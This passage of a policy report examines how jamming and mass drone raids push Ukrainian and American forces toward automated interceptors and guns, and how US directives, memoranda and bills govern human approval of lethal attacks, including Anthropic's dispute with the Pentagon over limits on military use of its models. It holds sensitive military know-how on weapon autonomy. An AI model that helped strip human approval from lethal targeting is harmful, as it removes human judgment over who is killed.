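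The greater danger is that a drone will attack its own side. Russian and Ukrainian soldiers fight at close quarters, often with similar equipment, and a small unit may have moved since the drone took off. An expert interviewed for UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* expected operators to remain necessary in the short and medium term. He said an operator can bring a drone to the right area and let it search there, but a drone that flies 200 kilometres alone may go wrong on the way and threaten friendly troops or civilians. For similar reasons, Valle (2026), in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, judged that full autonomy may be feasible but is hardly desirable for the military.

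These reasons to keep a person in the decision are weaker far behind the front, where there are few friendly troops to hit and a fuel tank is hard to confuse with anything else. X-Drone's long-range software already finds and attacks such targets without a pilot at the controls. Near the front, most targets are people and mistakes can kill an army's own soldiers. Cables and terminal guidance also already let many attacks there succeed despite jamming. Even an army with no moral reluctance would therefore probably automate the selection of distant objects first and the selection of people last.

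## Interceptor drones and automatic guns against mass drone raids

Jamming pushes attackers toward automation, and mass raids push defenders toward it, because more drones can arrive at once than people can deal with one at a time. In its largest drone attack on Ukraine up to mid-November 2026, Russia launched 1,567 drones and 56 missiles on 13 and 14 May, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Record number of Ukrainian drones launched at Russia*. On 16 November, Russia's defence ministry said its forces had shot down 1,336 Ukrainian drones overnight, and Moscow's mayor said about 600 had been heading for the region around the capital. Neither Russian figure has independent confirmation.

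On many nights Russia launches far fewer drones. On 15 November it launched 132, and Ukraine's air force reported stopping 106 of them, according to UNN's *Russia attacked Ukraine with 132 drones* (2026). Of the 132, 78 were jet-powered versions of the Shahed. These have sharply reduced the time available for an interception, according to Intelligence Online's *Ukraine air defences struggle against Russia's jet-powered drones* (2026). By the air force's count, made while several drones were still in the air, Ukraine stopped 78 percent of the jet-powered drones and 83 percent of the rest.

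Thomas Withington of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, says that, as a rule of thumb, about 10 percent of attacking drones get through. In Business Standard's *Russia says it shot down record 1,336 Ukrainian drones in overnight attacks* (2026), he calls it "a game of averages" in which launching more drones means more hits. This is true even if defenders stop the same share of a large raid as of a small one. If a large raid also overwhelms their crews, a larger share of the drones will get through.

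In the 2026 war with Iran, American forces fired hundreds of Patriot missiles at Iranian Shaheds. Within eight days of the first attacks, the US Army had bought 13,000 Merops, small interceptor drones that destroy other drones in flight. In October the Army opened a $4.15 billion marketplace where ten companies will sell counter-drone equipment, according to *Cheap drones caused costly damage during the Iran war* (Udinmwen, 2026).

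### What it costs to shoot down a Shahed

A Shahed costs roughly $30,000 to $50,000, and Military Times' *Video purportedly shows Ukrainian unit running down Russian Shahed* (2026) gives prices for most of the weapons that can stop one. *US Army wants a surface-to-air missile that can destroy small drones* (Peck, 2026) reports the price limit for a new anti-drone missile the Army is seeking. The last column assumes a $40,000 Shahed and a hit with the first shot.

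| Weapon | Price of one | Spent per dollar of Shahed destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot missile | More than $3 million | More than $75 |
| Missile the US Army wants | Under $150,000 | Under $3.75 |
| Merops interceptor drone | About $15,000 | About 38 cents |
| Ukrainian interceptor drone | $1,000 to $3,000 | About 3 to 8 cents |

The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine puts the success rate of interceptor drones at just over 60 percent. At 60 percent, each kill takes an average of 1.7 interceptors, which would raise the cost per kill with Merops to about $25,000, still less than the price of a Shahed. Military Times also mentions cost ratios as favourable to Ukraine as 85 to 1, but these prices give at most 50 to 1, and they leave out radars and crews.

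Cheap interceptor drones shift a defender's shortage from missiles, such as Patriots, to staff. Ukraine made 100,000 interceptor drones in a year, and by February 2026 they accounted for 30 percent of the drones it destroyed. Colonel Yurii Cherevashenko, who commands Ukraine's unmanned air defences, said in Ukrainska Pravda's *Interceptor drones down one in three Russian drones* (2026) that production was no problem and that staffing was the biggest challenge.

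### One crew or nine

Software can reduce the number of crews needed to defend against a mass drone raid. Suppose 60 drones cross a sector in 10 minutes, and each needs 90 seconds of a crew's attention. That makes 5,400 seconds of work, and each crew has 600 seconds, so the sector needs nine crews. If software handles everything except a 10-second approval per drone, the work falls to 600 seconds, which one crew can just manage.

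One new Ukrainian interceptor needs a crew of at least three: a pilot, a guidance operator and a driver who is also a sapper, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine unveils 450 km/h drone interceptor*. With crews of that size, software would cut the sector's staff from 27 people to three. The assumed 90 seconds is also short for a chase flown by hand. At its top speed of 300 kilometres an hour, the French X-Wing interceptor described in Army Recognition's *France's Alta Ares deploys X-Wing and Black Bird interceptors* would take three minutes to reach the end of its 15-kilometre range.

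Beyond 60 drones, the time needed to approve each attack becomes the limit. A raid of 120 would leave one crew five seconds for each decision. Real raids are also uneven. If 20 of the 60 drones arrived in the same minute, an operator could approve only six attacks in that minute. Misses add more work. At a 60 percent success rate, destroying all 60 drones takes about 100 attempts, so the sector would need 15 crews without the software and two with it.

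An army could hire more people to approve attacks, and they could work far from the front. Ukrainian operators already control some interceptors from hundreds of kilometres away. An army could also let an operator approve attacks on a group of drones with one button press. The American directive might still class that as semi-autonomous, provided the operator had selected that specific group. The cheapest solution is to stop requiring approval and give the operator only a veto.

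Airbus has built this choice into its Bird of Prey interceptor. After identifying a threat, the system prompts the operator for permission to attack. According to Airbus' *Bird of Prey* (2026), it proceeds once the operator agrees or, "depending on the chosen setup, does not intervene". Changing the settings thus moves the operator from in the loop, approving each attack, to on the loop, able to veto it. An operator with a veto needs to act only when the software makes a mistake, but has to spot that mistake among dozens of correct choices.

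Bird of Prey was still in trials in 2026. That September, the Dutch company Intelic also tested a system for intercepting drones. Its software combined radar and camera data to detect a mock enemy drone, a reconnaissance drone confirmed what it was, and a person ordered the interceptor's launch. Intelic's founder, Maurits Korthals Altes, said in Military Times' *Dutch firm uses AI to help drone systems ‘talk’ on Ukraine’s battlefield* (2026) that the process could be fully autonomous. He added that a commander facing a jet-powered drone sometimes has only a few seconds to decide whether to fire.

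### What armies have bought, and where the person sits

Ukraine has automated most of the interception but left the decision to attack to a person. Ukrainian forces have tested one interceptor in combat in the Kharkiv region that automates 95 percent of the work, according to the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Next-generation interceptors*. The operator watches the incoming drones, selects one and gives the order to attack. The interceptor then flies to the drone, identifies it as an enemy drone and destroys it.

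In the newest version of LITAVR, another Ukrainian interceptor, the human decision comes later. The drone takes off and catches up with its target on its own, then slows down a few hundred metres away and follows the target until the operator presses "Intercept". Interfax-Ukraine's *F-drones showed the operation of the world's first 100% autonomous copter drone-interceptor* describes a successful field test, with combat tests still to come. Despite the headline, an operator has to approve the attack.

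This timing matters because, according to the drone-maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy, Ukraine's rule requires a person at the last step even for interceptors. LITAVR meets that standard. The Kharkiv system seems to meet a looser one, since its operator decides before the interceptor has found the target with its own sensors. If the interceptor then attacked a different drone nearby, software would have made the final choice.

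Ukraine also has an automatic gun turret, used by more than ten military units, that detects and tracks drones and calculates their flight path. The operator then confirms the attack with one button press. In *Over 10 military units are now equipped with a Ukrainian AI-powered turret*, the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine recommends the turret against drones on fibre-optic cables, which jammers cannot stop. The cables keep a human pilot in control of the attack drone, but they also give defenders a reason to automate their guns.

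**Merops** is an American fixed-wing interceptor drone about three feet long, with a top speed of 280 kilometres an hour and a two-kilogram fragmentation warhead. Its maker, Perennial Autonomy, also makes the Bumblebee. If an enemy jams the drone's links, it can home in on a target's heat or radio signals. Army Secretary Dan Driscoll told Congress in April 2026 that Merops had protected American troops, and in October the Army said it had become an official acquisition programme in 142 days (Newdick, 2026, *Army Explains How Merops Interceptor Drone Became Program Of Record*).

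The United States has therefore acknowledged fielding Merops, but what the operator does after launch is less clear. In a November 2025 demonstration, soldiers launched one from a pickup truck to show that it could "autonomously locate and engage targets", according to Military Times' *US Army turns to Ukraine-tested drones to counter Iranian UAV threat* (2026). If that is literally true, Merops selects its own targets and is an autonomous weapon against objects, like Harpy. But the phrase could also describe a drone that homes in on a target assigned by an operator, which would make Merops semi-autonomous.

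Claims about Merops's performance also vary. Brigadier General Curtis King, who commands an American air-defence unit in Europe, said in November 2025 that it accounted for 40 percent of Shaheds destroyed in Ukraine. But Military Times' *NATO nations size up an interceptor-drone bazaar where low price is everything* (2026) reported in May 2026 that the Ukrainian news site Militarnyi had counted just over 1,000 Shahed-type interceptions by Merops in nearly two years. Russia launched more drones than that in a single attack the same month. A German company that helps produce Merops later put the total at over 4,000 Russian drones, still far short of King's share. The Pentagon has not published a success rate from the Middle East.

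In July 2026 the US Marine Corps selected Bullfrog, a robotic mount that aims and fires an ordinary machine gun. Its maker, Allen Control Systems, announced that the Marines would add it, under a prototype agreement, to vehicles that now stop drones mainly by jamming. The company says the US Army and Navy have already deployed it. With an M240 machine gun, Bullfrog has a range of nearly half a mile, and the company puts the cost of a kill at as little as $10, according to Military Times' *US Marine Corps turns to AI-powered Bullfrog as drone threats expand* (2026).

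The gun can also track and target people, as TechSpot's *The Marines' new AI gun can track and target people* (2026) points out. The company says an operator has to approve fire and that its software prevents fully autonomous attacks. Firstpost's earlier *US military planning to use AI-powered machine guns to counter drone attacks* described the company as willing to provide full autonomy if the US military wanted it. The restriction therefore appears to reflect the customer's requests rather than a technical limit.

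In the JURIST article *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them*, Elliot Winter, a lecturer in international law, cites Bullfrog as an example of a fielded autonomous weapon. Bullfrog does not meet the American definition he quotes, because it aims itself but waits for approval, and so does not engage targets without an operator. It is harder to classify under the description agreed in Geneva, which depends on what a weapon can do. If a software update is all that separates Bullfrog from firing on its own, states could reasonably disagree about whether it already has that capability.

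### The Pentagon's counter-drone memorandum

American officials have also made it easier to get such weapons approved. In autumn 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memorandum on counter-drone equipment, partly in response to unidentified drones flying over American bases. It requires officials to record any delay or refusal of a request to use the equipment as a "risk of inaction" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

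According to the Pentagon's announcement, carried by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, an official who refuses a request has to explain why in writing to the counter-drone task force, JIATF-401. If an official does not act within 30 days, the unit that made the request notifies Hegseth's office. Lawyers should generally finish reviewing a weapon within 10 days of receiving the information they need. Approval to connect tested systems to military networks should take days or weeks, not months.

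Hegseth's corrected copy, dated 5 November, changed who handles the legal work. The earlier version gave a role to a deputy general counsel attached to the Pentagon's new office for unmanned systems, who was also to help coordinate a "fielding review". The corrected copy removes that lawyer's role and the line about the fielding review. Under it, completed legal reviews go to the Pentagon's general counsel through the task force's own legal adviser. The Pentagon did not immediately explain the change, which may only correct an error about who does what, since legal reviews are still compulsory.

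Neither version, as described, authorises weapons to fire without approval. According to the announcement, the memorandum leaves existing rules on the use of counter-drone systems unchanged. But the memorandum makes it harder for a cautious official to refuse, because the official must now defend the refusal to a task force created to get the equipment into service.

Under one provision, the armed services may skip a repeat weapons-safety review only if the system, its configuration and its use are the same as before and no significant change has created a new risk. Aiming Bullfrog at people instead of drones would be a different use, so an earlier approval against drones should not cover it.

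### Could weapons for drones lead to weapons for people?

Much of the equipment used against drones can already attack people or other targets on the ground. Bullfrog could fire at a person without any changes to its cameras, motors or machine gun. Halley, an American drone that the Pentagon evaluated in May 2026, can both intercept drones and strike distant targets, according to Camargos Pereira (2026), in *SOF Week 2026*. Ukraine's defence ministry says LITAVR can also operate against ground targets, in Censor.net's *Defense Ministry speaks about Ukrainian LITAVR interceptor drone with homing system*. It presents a faster jet-powered interceptor as a weapon against air, ground and surface targets in *Alexa Spatium vs. "Gerans" and "Shaheds"*. UNN's *Europeans have created a powerful vehicle for launching dozens of drones* reports that a new European military vehicle can carry either 32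 interceptors or 64 strike and reconnaissance drones in the same launchers.

Software can also be easy to repurpose. Fortem Technologies, an American company, first developed its radar system to help delivery drones avoid other aircraft. According to Undark's *The Technology for Autonomous Weapons Exists. What Now?*, making the system chase aircraft instead was almost as simple as changing a plus sign to a minus sign in the code. Teaching a weapon to recognise soldiers takes more work, but other companies, including the Bumblebee's maker, have done it.

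Habits formed against drones could carry over when the same weapons are used against people. An operator who has approved hundreds of correct suggestions about drones may approve one about a person on the ground just as quickly. Commanders who have seen a gun work well when its operator had only a veto may find it strange to require approval when infantry attack the same position. Bode and Watts made a similar argument about older air-defence systems.

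But shared equipment does not prove that drone defence is the cause. In two cases, the technology moved from attack to defence. Eric Schmidt set out to build attack drones, but his Ukrainian hosts persuaded him that interceptors were a better investment. The Bumblebee was already attacking ground targets in Ukraine before July 2026, when JIATF-401 and Army Rangers assessed a new version with software for recognising and destroying small drones. Biesecker (2026), in *Interview with Lt. Col. Adam Scher*, describes the aim as "autonomous kinetic defeat".

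Automatic aiming for ground combat has also developed separately from drone defence. The US Navy's engineers developed a system that automates detection and tracking for guns on warships, unmanned boats and light armoured vehicles. NAVSEA, the command that builds and maintains the Navy's ships, says the goal is to make direct-fire weapons in general more automated and quicker to engage targets. Armies would probably have acquired guns that can follow a person even if cheap attack drones had never appeared. Drone defence could give them experience of letting such guns fire without human approval.

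There are good reasons to doubt that such permission would extend to people. A drone in flight is easier to identify than an enemy soldier, and it cannot surrender. Fortem's software learned to tell drones from birds partly because drones have propellers, and mistaking a bird for a drone wastes only an interceptor. Aircraft can still be misidentified, as in the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, and Shaheds can be hard to spot among the civilian and commercial flights over the Gulf. Better tracking and radio identification can help a weapon distinguish hostile aircraft from others, but they would not help it recognise that a wounded man had stopped fighting.

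Speed also matters much less against people. A drone cruising at 150 kilometres an hour crosses Bullfrog's half-mile range in about 19 seconds, so a 10-second approval uses up half that time. A soldier walking at five kilometres an hour needs almost 10 minutes to cover the same distance. Soldiers run, take cover and appear at close range, so a gunner will often have less time than that. Still, a commander who wants a gun to fire at infantry without approval would usually have to justify that by a shortage of soldiers or a broken radio link, not by human reaction times.

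Law and policy also distinguish between targeting objects and targeting people. The American directive exempts supervised defensive weapons only if they target objects. Buyers have sometimes been stricter than the rules require. Fortem's interceptor catches drones in a net, but the company's co-founder, Adam Robertson, told Undark around the end of 2024 that "without exception, our customers want a human in that loop".

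Spillover from attacking drones to attacking people is therefore plausible, but so far the only evidence is shared equipment. Stronger evidence would be an order allowing units to use a counter-drone gun's automatic mode against infantry, a software update that gave an interceptor a target profile for people and removed the need for approval, or a request for senior review of an existing counter-drone weapon for use against people. Training records could provide evidence before the rules changed, for instance if they showed operators approving attacks on people as quickly as attacks on drones.

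If an army first let a gun fire at drones without human approval, then cited that experience when it extended the permission to human targets, drone defence would have contributed to the change. A Marine approving a Bullfrog shot at an enemy soldier would not be evidence of this, because soldiers have been choosing to fire machine guns at each other for more than a century.

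## United States: permitted by policy, not acknowledged as fielded

US policy would allow the military to field a weapon that selects and attacks people without a human decision. According to the Congressional Research Service, senior officials had not publicly confirmed as of March 2026 that the military had any lethal autonomous weapons.

The Congressional Research Service uses "lethal autonomous weapon systems" for weapons that leave people out of the loop, and treats supervised weapons as a separate category. The officials' silence therefore concerns unsupervised weapons. It doesn't conflict with the long service of Phalanx and Aegis, which are supervised but still count as autonomous weapons under the Pentagon's own definition.

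### Directive 3000.09, step by step

The Pentagon issued its rules, Directive 3000.09, in 2012 and last revised them in January 2023. They set out what a weapon must be able to do, how the military must test it and who must approve it, but they ban no type of weapon.

The central rule is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In an August 2018 paper, the US government called "appropriate" a flexible term because the right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and functions of the same weapon. The Congressional Research Service interprets human judgment as involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, which does not require a person to control every shot.

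Suppose a commander knows that only enemy soldiers hold a stretch of trench, and sends a drone to attack anyone it finds there in the next 20 minutes. The commander has arguably exercised judgment in this sense, though nobody approves the individual attacks. As NDTV notes, this is far less than the meaningful human control campaigners want.

The military must also test the weapon under realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts. The weapon has to finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off or ask the operator for further input, so a drone that has lost its radio link would have to break off. Changes to the software require more testing. The directive's glossary defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", so the directive does not demand the lowest possible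 risk.

Unless exempt, an autonomous weapon also needs approval from senior officials at two points. The first is before formal development, when it needs the agreement of the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who is the country's second-highest military officer. They check the design, including whether it accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets, and whether lawyers have completed a preliminary review.

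Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the research under secretary as one of the three reviewing officials. The officials now review results instead of plans, and must verify that the weapon worked in realistic tests, its operators are adequately trained, engineers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways, and a full legal review is complete.

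Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the 2023 revision to reporters, said it did not cover laboratory work and field experiments, according to the trade publication Breaking Defense. The military could therefore build an experimental drone that hunts for people and try it on a test range without asking the three officials. It could not use this exemption to send the prototype to war, because the U.S. Department of Defense would count that as fielding.

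An approval covers only the weapon and use that the officials considered. If the weapon's algorithms or intended targets later change substantially, for example from trucks to soldiers, it needs both reviews again.

### The exemptions and the waiver

The directive exempts several kinds of weapon from the two senior reviews, but none of the exemptions for autonomous weapons covers attacks on people. The table shows how the rules apply to some typical cases.

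| Weapon and use | Senior reviews? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that strikes a soldier its pilot has chosen | No | Semi-autonomous, with no autonomous mode |
| Phalanx firing at missiles while its crew supervises | No | Defends a crewed ship against objects |
| Supervised gun on a robot vehicle, firing at attacking drones | No | Defends a deployed robot vehicle against objects |
| Jammer that selects enemy drones by itself | No | Non-lethal, and only for use against objects |
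| The robot vehicle's gun, firing at soldiers without approval | Yes | Its targets are people |
| Drone that searches a trench line for soldiers | Yes | Its targets are people |
| Anti-personnel mine | No | The directive does not apply to mines |

A weapon with an autonomous mode for use against people needs the reviews even if its operators are under orders to approve every attack. But this applies only if the military intends the weapon to work in that mode, so a gun like Bullfrog probably does not need the reviews for now.

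The 2023 revision widened the exemptions from senior approval to cover weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles, as long as they select only objects. Zachary Kallenborn, the researcher who helped publicize the UN report on Libya, told Breaking Defense that almost any shot by a drone in enemy territory could be justified as self-defence. He gave the example of a robot dog that carries supplies and is armed with an automatic cannon. If it wandered into a formation of enemy tanks, it could fight them without senior approval, even though the tanks would have people inside.

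The revision also extended the exemption for defending bases and ships to networked weapons, whose supervisor may be somewhere else. According to Breaking Defense's interpretation, such a weapon is allowed to keep firing if the network fails and nobody on site is watching. That could save a base whose communications an enemy has jammed before a missile attack, but it could also lead to accidents like the Patriot shootdowns of 2003.

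Hegseth's counter-drone memorandum, signed on 28 September 2026, makes it even easier to field weapons that mostly fall under these exemptions. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, officials are to issue interim approvals when tests indicate low or manageable risk, so that troops can use a system before the paperwork is finished.

The deputy secretary of defence can waive both senior reviews in cases of "urgent military need", including for weapons intended for use against people. The waiver does not cover the directive's separate requirements for testing and legal review. *Section 1061 of the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* requires the defence secretary to notify the congressional defence committees of any waiver within 30 days, describing the weapon, the reason and the expected duration. The same duty will apply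 to waivers under any directive that replaces this one.

### Whether any weapon has gone through the reviews

In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the senior review. Either nobody had proposed a weapon that needed it, or the deputy secretary had waived the review each time. When members of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots asked in early 2023 how often the Pentagon had used the process, officials said they could not comment on specific weapons. A weapon may have entered review since 2019, or officials may have become more careful about what they disclosed.

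Congress has since required the defence secretary to report every year until the end of 2029 on the "approval and deployment" of lethal autonomous weapons, and the 2026 act added legal reviews to what the reports must cover. The reports go to the defence committees, and the Congressional Research Service described the requirement in its March briefing without citing anything from a report. Members of those committees may therefore know of weapons that the public does not.

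Some outside experts doubt that the United States is hiding much. In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, published in mid-2026, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande wrote that nobody had fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy", meaning a drone that receives a goal and works out for itself how to get there, find the target and strike it. That requires more than selecting and engaging a target. Later in the paper, they also wrote that Russia was already fielding fully autonomous systems, which is hard to reconcile with their first claim.

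### The January memorandum and the April doctrine

In January 2026 Hegseth issued a memorandum calling for an "AI-first" military. In a speech that month he said moving too slowly was a greater risk to national security than "imperfect alignment", according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. Alignment usually means getting AI systems to do what people intend.

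Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* goes further, and probably too far, in arguing that the memorandum "apparently removed" the requirement for appropriate human judgment. The requirement is part of Directive 3000.09, which the Congressional Research Service still described as Pentagon policy in late March and which a defence official cited as current policy in June. Human Rights Watch quotes no passage of the memorandum that repeals the requirement. Still, a programme manager ordered to hurry may give less weight to a rule that the order leaves out.

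In April, the military revised its targeting doctrine, its official procedure for choosing what to attack, without announcing the change. The latest public edition dates from 2018, but Bloomberg News obtained the new text, and NDTV carried its report. The doctrine describes an expected shift from current practice, in which a human initiates each action, to future systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". That would move the person from in the loop to on the loop. The doctrine adds that the speed of war and rivals' progress in AI "may require" completely autonomous systems.

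This is a forecast in a new chapter on the future of targeting, and it does not authorise any weapon. Elsewhere, the doctrine keeps commanders responsible for obeying the laws of war and warns them against relying too heavily on AI. It calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but does not provide any.

When Bloomberg asked about the doctrine, a Pentagon official replied that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". This is the closest thing to a public denial that American forces use such weapons. Phalanx and Aegis do select and strike targets in their automatic modes, so the statement is true only if "AI" excludes the fixed if-then rules they follow. It is also hard to reconcile with the Army's demonstration of Merops, if that interceptor selects its own targets.

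In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, another official said that, under Directive 3000.09, a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". The directive does not require an operator in the loop, and its review procedure exists to approve weapons that can attack without one.

Officials thus describe a stricter standard in public than the one they have to follow. By Richard Price's test, this suggests they expect people to disapprove of machines choosing whom to kill. The doctrine is closer to the kind of evidence Nina Tannenwald looked for, because it shows what the military tells its own officers. It mentions "serious moral and legal dilemmas", but as problems for guidelines to reduce, and it gives no sign that these dilemmas would rule the weapons out.

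### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and required a review every year.

There was no public sign of a revised directive by early December. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or issued a new version without publishing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine. By law, the defence secretary must tell the defence committees about any change to the directive within 30 days and explain the reasons, so Congress should know which happened.

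The memorandum says little about what the new version should contain. It neither repeats the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" nor tells the Pentagon to drop it. The update must ensure that AI systems respect the chain of command and fit the memorandum's general policy of adopting AI faster and removing "unnecessary barriers". But that policy also requires AI to be controllable, which the memorandum defines as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and to take corrective action. Nobody can monitor or correct a drone that keeps searching for targets after its communications link fails. A strict reading would therefore count against the out-of-the-loop weapons that many critics fear the new directive will encourage.

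Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth asking what the revision would take into account. He told NOTUS that taking people out of the decision to kill would make it easier to go to war. Horowitz, who led the 2023 revision, was less worried because he trusts the military to want weapons that work reliably.

Others want to change the definitions. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, favours updating them rather than rewriting them completely. Bondar and Mande would extend the term "autonomous weapon" to software that selects targets and commands other weapons. Under the present directive, people tend to look for autonomy in the drone or missile. If a computer at headquarters chose a target and sent a simple missile to its coordinates, the missile would not have selected the target.

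Claude, a model made by Anthropic, reportedly helped American forces orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, according to NOTUS, an average of one every 86 seconds. This rate does not show that anyone skipped checks, because many people can check targets in parallel. But at this pace, human judgment may be under most pressure when people check targets, a step that a rule about the weapon alone may not cover.

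### The October audit

A directive restrains the military only if officials have the staff and expertise to apply it. In October the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported that 29 of the 64 efforts in the Pentagon's Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway were still incomplete in April 2026. The strategy covers more than weapons, but the directive requires any AI in an autonomous weapon to be consistent with it, and the senior reviewers have to verify this.

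The office responsible had filled three of its ten posts by February, and officials told the auditors that they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. A council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 and still had no charter, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026).

The GAO also surveyed officials working on ten AI projects, including some that automatically identify targets. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's responsible-AI principles, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment. The sample was small, at ten of more than 300 projects, and some were at an early stage. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that the principles come from a memorandum and are not binding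 instructions. The Pentagon accepted the GAO's two recommendations, on staffing and on the council, but had not carried them out by 22 October.

The administration's budget request would cut the Pentagon's independent testing office by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Under the directive, that office sets the standards for testing autonomous weapons in realistic conditions and judges whether the weapons it oversees have met them. With fewer testers, approvals will either take longer or rest on less evidence, and Hegseth has made clear he does not want delays.

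### Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic, a Pentagon supplier, has also tried to set limits. It provided AI for the military's classified networks, including for operations against Iran, but would not allow its use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The company doubted the technology's reliability and also argued that humans should make the final decision to use force.

On 27 February 2026 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk". He soon signed a deal with its competitor OpenAI, which agreed to "any lawful use" of its products, according to Human Rights Watch. The government rejected any restrictions by the supplier and argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. A military has good reason to worry about losing a tool it depends on, but the same worry would apply to any company that keeps control over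 its software, whatever the company's views on weapons.

In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but on 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The September ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

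The White House has made such refusals harder. Its June memorandum requires contracts or other means to prevent companies from blocking, disabling or degrading AI systems that troops depend on. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, as far as the law allows. Fudan University cites an analysis by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that links the first requirement directly to the Anthropic dispute. Agencies can grant exceptions of up to a year, which suggests the government expects to need some uncooperative suppliers for a while.

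One company's refusal can therefore delay a government, but it can hardly stop one that has other suppliers. Limiting the military to "any lawful use" rules out little, because no treaty or American policy bans these weapons by name. Small attack drones like the Bumblebee don't need a model like Claude to pick out soldiers. Anthropic has more influence over software that helps headquarters choose targets, at least until a competitor's product is as good. Its objection about reliability will weaken as the technology improves, but that improvement need not weaken its view that a human should make the final decision.

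### The Autonomous Warfare Command

Hegseth announced a new military command for drones and robots on 30 September 2026 (Vincent 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). The team setting it up, Project Agincourt, aims to send the president a nominee for commander by 7 January and to have the command operating by 1 October 2027.

The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which buys and develops autonomous systems, began in late 2025 with $225 million. The administration then requested roughly $54 billion for the group for fiscal year 2027, about 240 times as much.

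A memorandum of 30 November defines the command's mission as building and sustaining cheap "unmanned capabilities" in large numbers (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The mission statement does not specify who will select targets, and an unmanned drone may have a pilot who chooses every one. So despite its name, the command is not evidence that the United States is about to let weapons choose human targets.

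On 1 October the Army's acting secretary, Adam Telle, ordered it to speed up the fielding of "autonomous fires" (weapons such as artillery and rockets) and combat vehicles by fiscal year 2028, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. If any of these systems is to select people as targets, it will have to pass both senior reviews or get a waiver, and Congress would have to be told of a waiver within a month.

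Sources disagree on whether the command needs an act of Congress. Vincent writes that it does. National Law Review argues that the president can create it under existing law if he notifies Congress within 60 days, though its commander would need Senate confirmation and its special powers over budgets and purchasing might need legislation. The second account is more convincing because Trump re-established US Space Command this way in 2019. The November memorandum notes that Hegseth could delegate powers he already has if legislation fails in Congress. Support for the command in the annual defence bill looked weak by early December, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*.

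### The bills in Congress

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its version of that defence bill on 10 June 2026. Much of its text on autonomous weapons came from two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. The bill would write the directive's review process into law, so that a defence secretary could no longer abolish it on their own authority.

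The bill would also make "appropriate levels of human judgment" more specific. Weapons would have to allow human supervision, include a way to intervene or end an attack, and have a fail-safe that enables manual control. They would also have to record how they selected targets, which would give investigators the kind of evidence missing from the reported attack near Chasiv Yar. The Pentagon would collect reports of failures and near misses in one place. But NOTUS found that the bill did not spell out what human judgment would look like in practice.

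The Arms Control Association describes the committee's bill as largely endorsing lethal autonomous weapons. The bill urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, and its only categorical ban in this area is on letting AI or autonomous systems decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, proposed stricter rules in the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (HALO Act). A named commander would be accountable for each attack or class of attacks and would have "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control" over it. The Pentagon would have to review its existing weapons and stop using any that it could not certify.

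Under the HALO Act, an uncrewed weapon that lost contact, for example through jamming, could also select and engage only targets that an authorised operator had already selected. This might not forbid the fallback that X-Drone's founder described, in which drones hunt on their own after losing their pilot, because the bill's list of targets includes "general classes or specific types" as well as individuals and particular groups. A military lawyer could argue that an operator who had selected the class "enemy infantry" before the link failed had met the requirement. The clause would be much stronger if it required the operator to have selected the individual target or a specific group.

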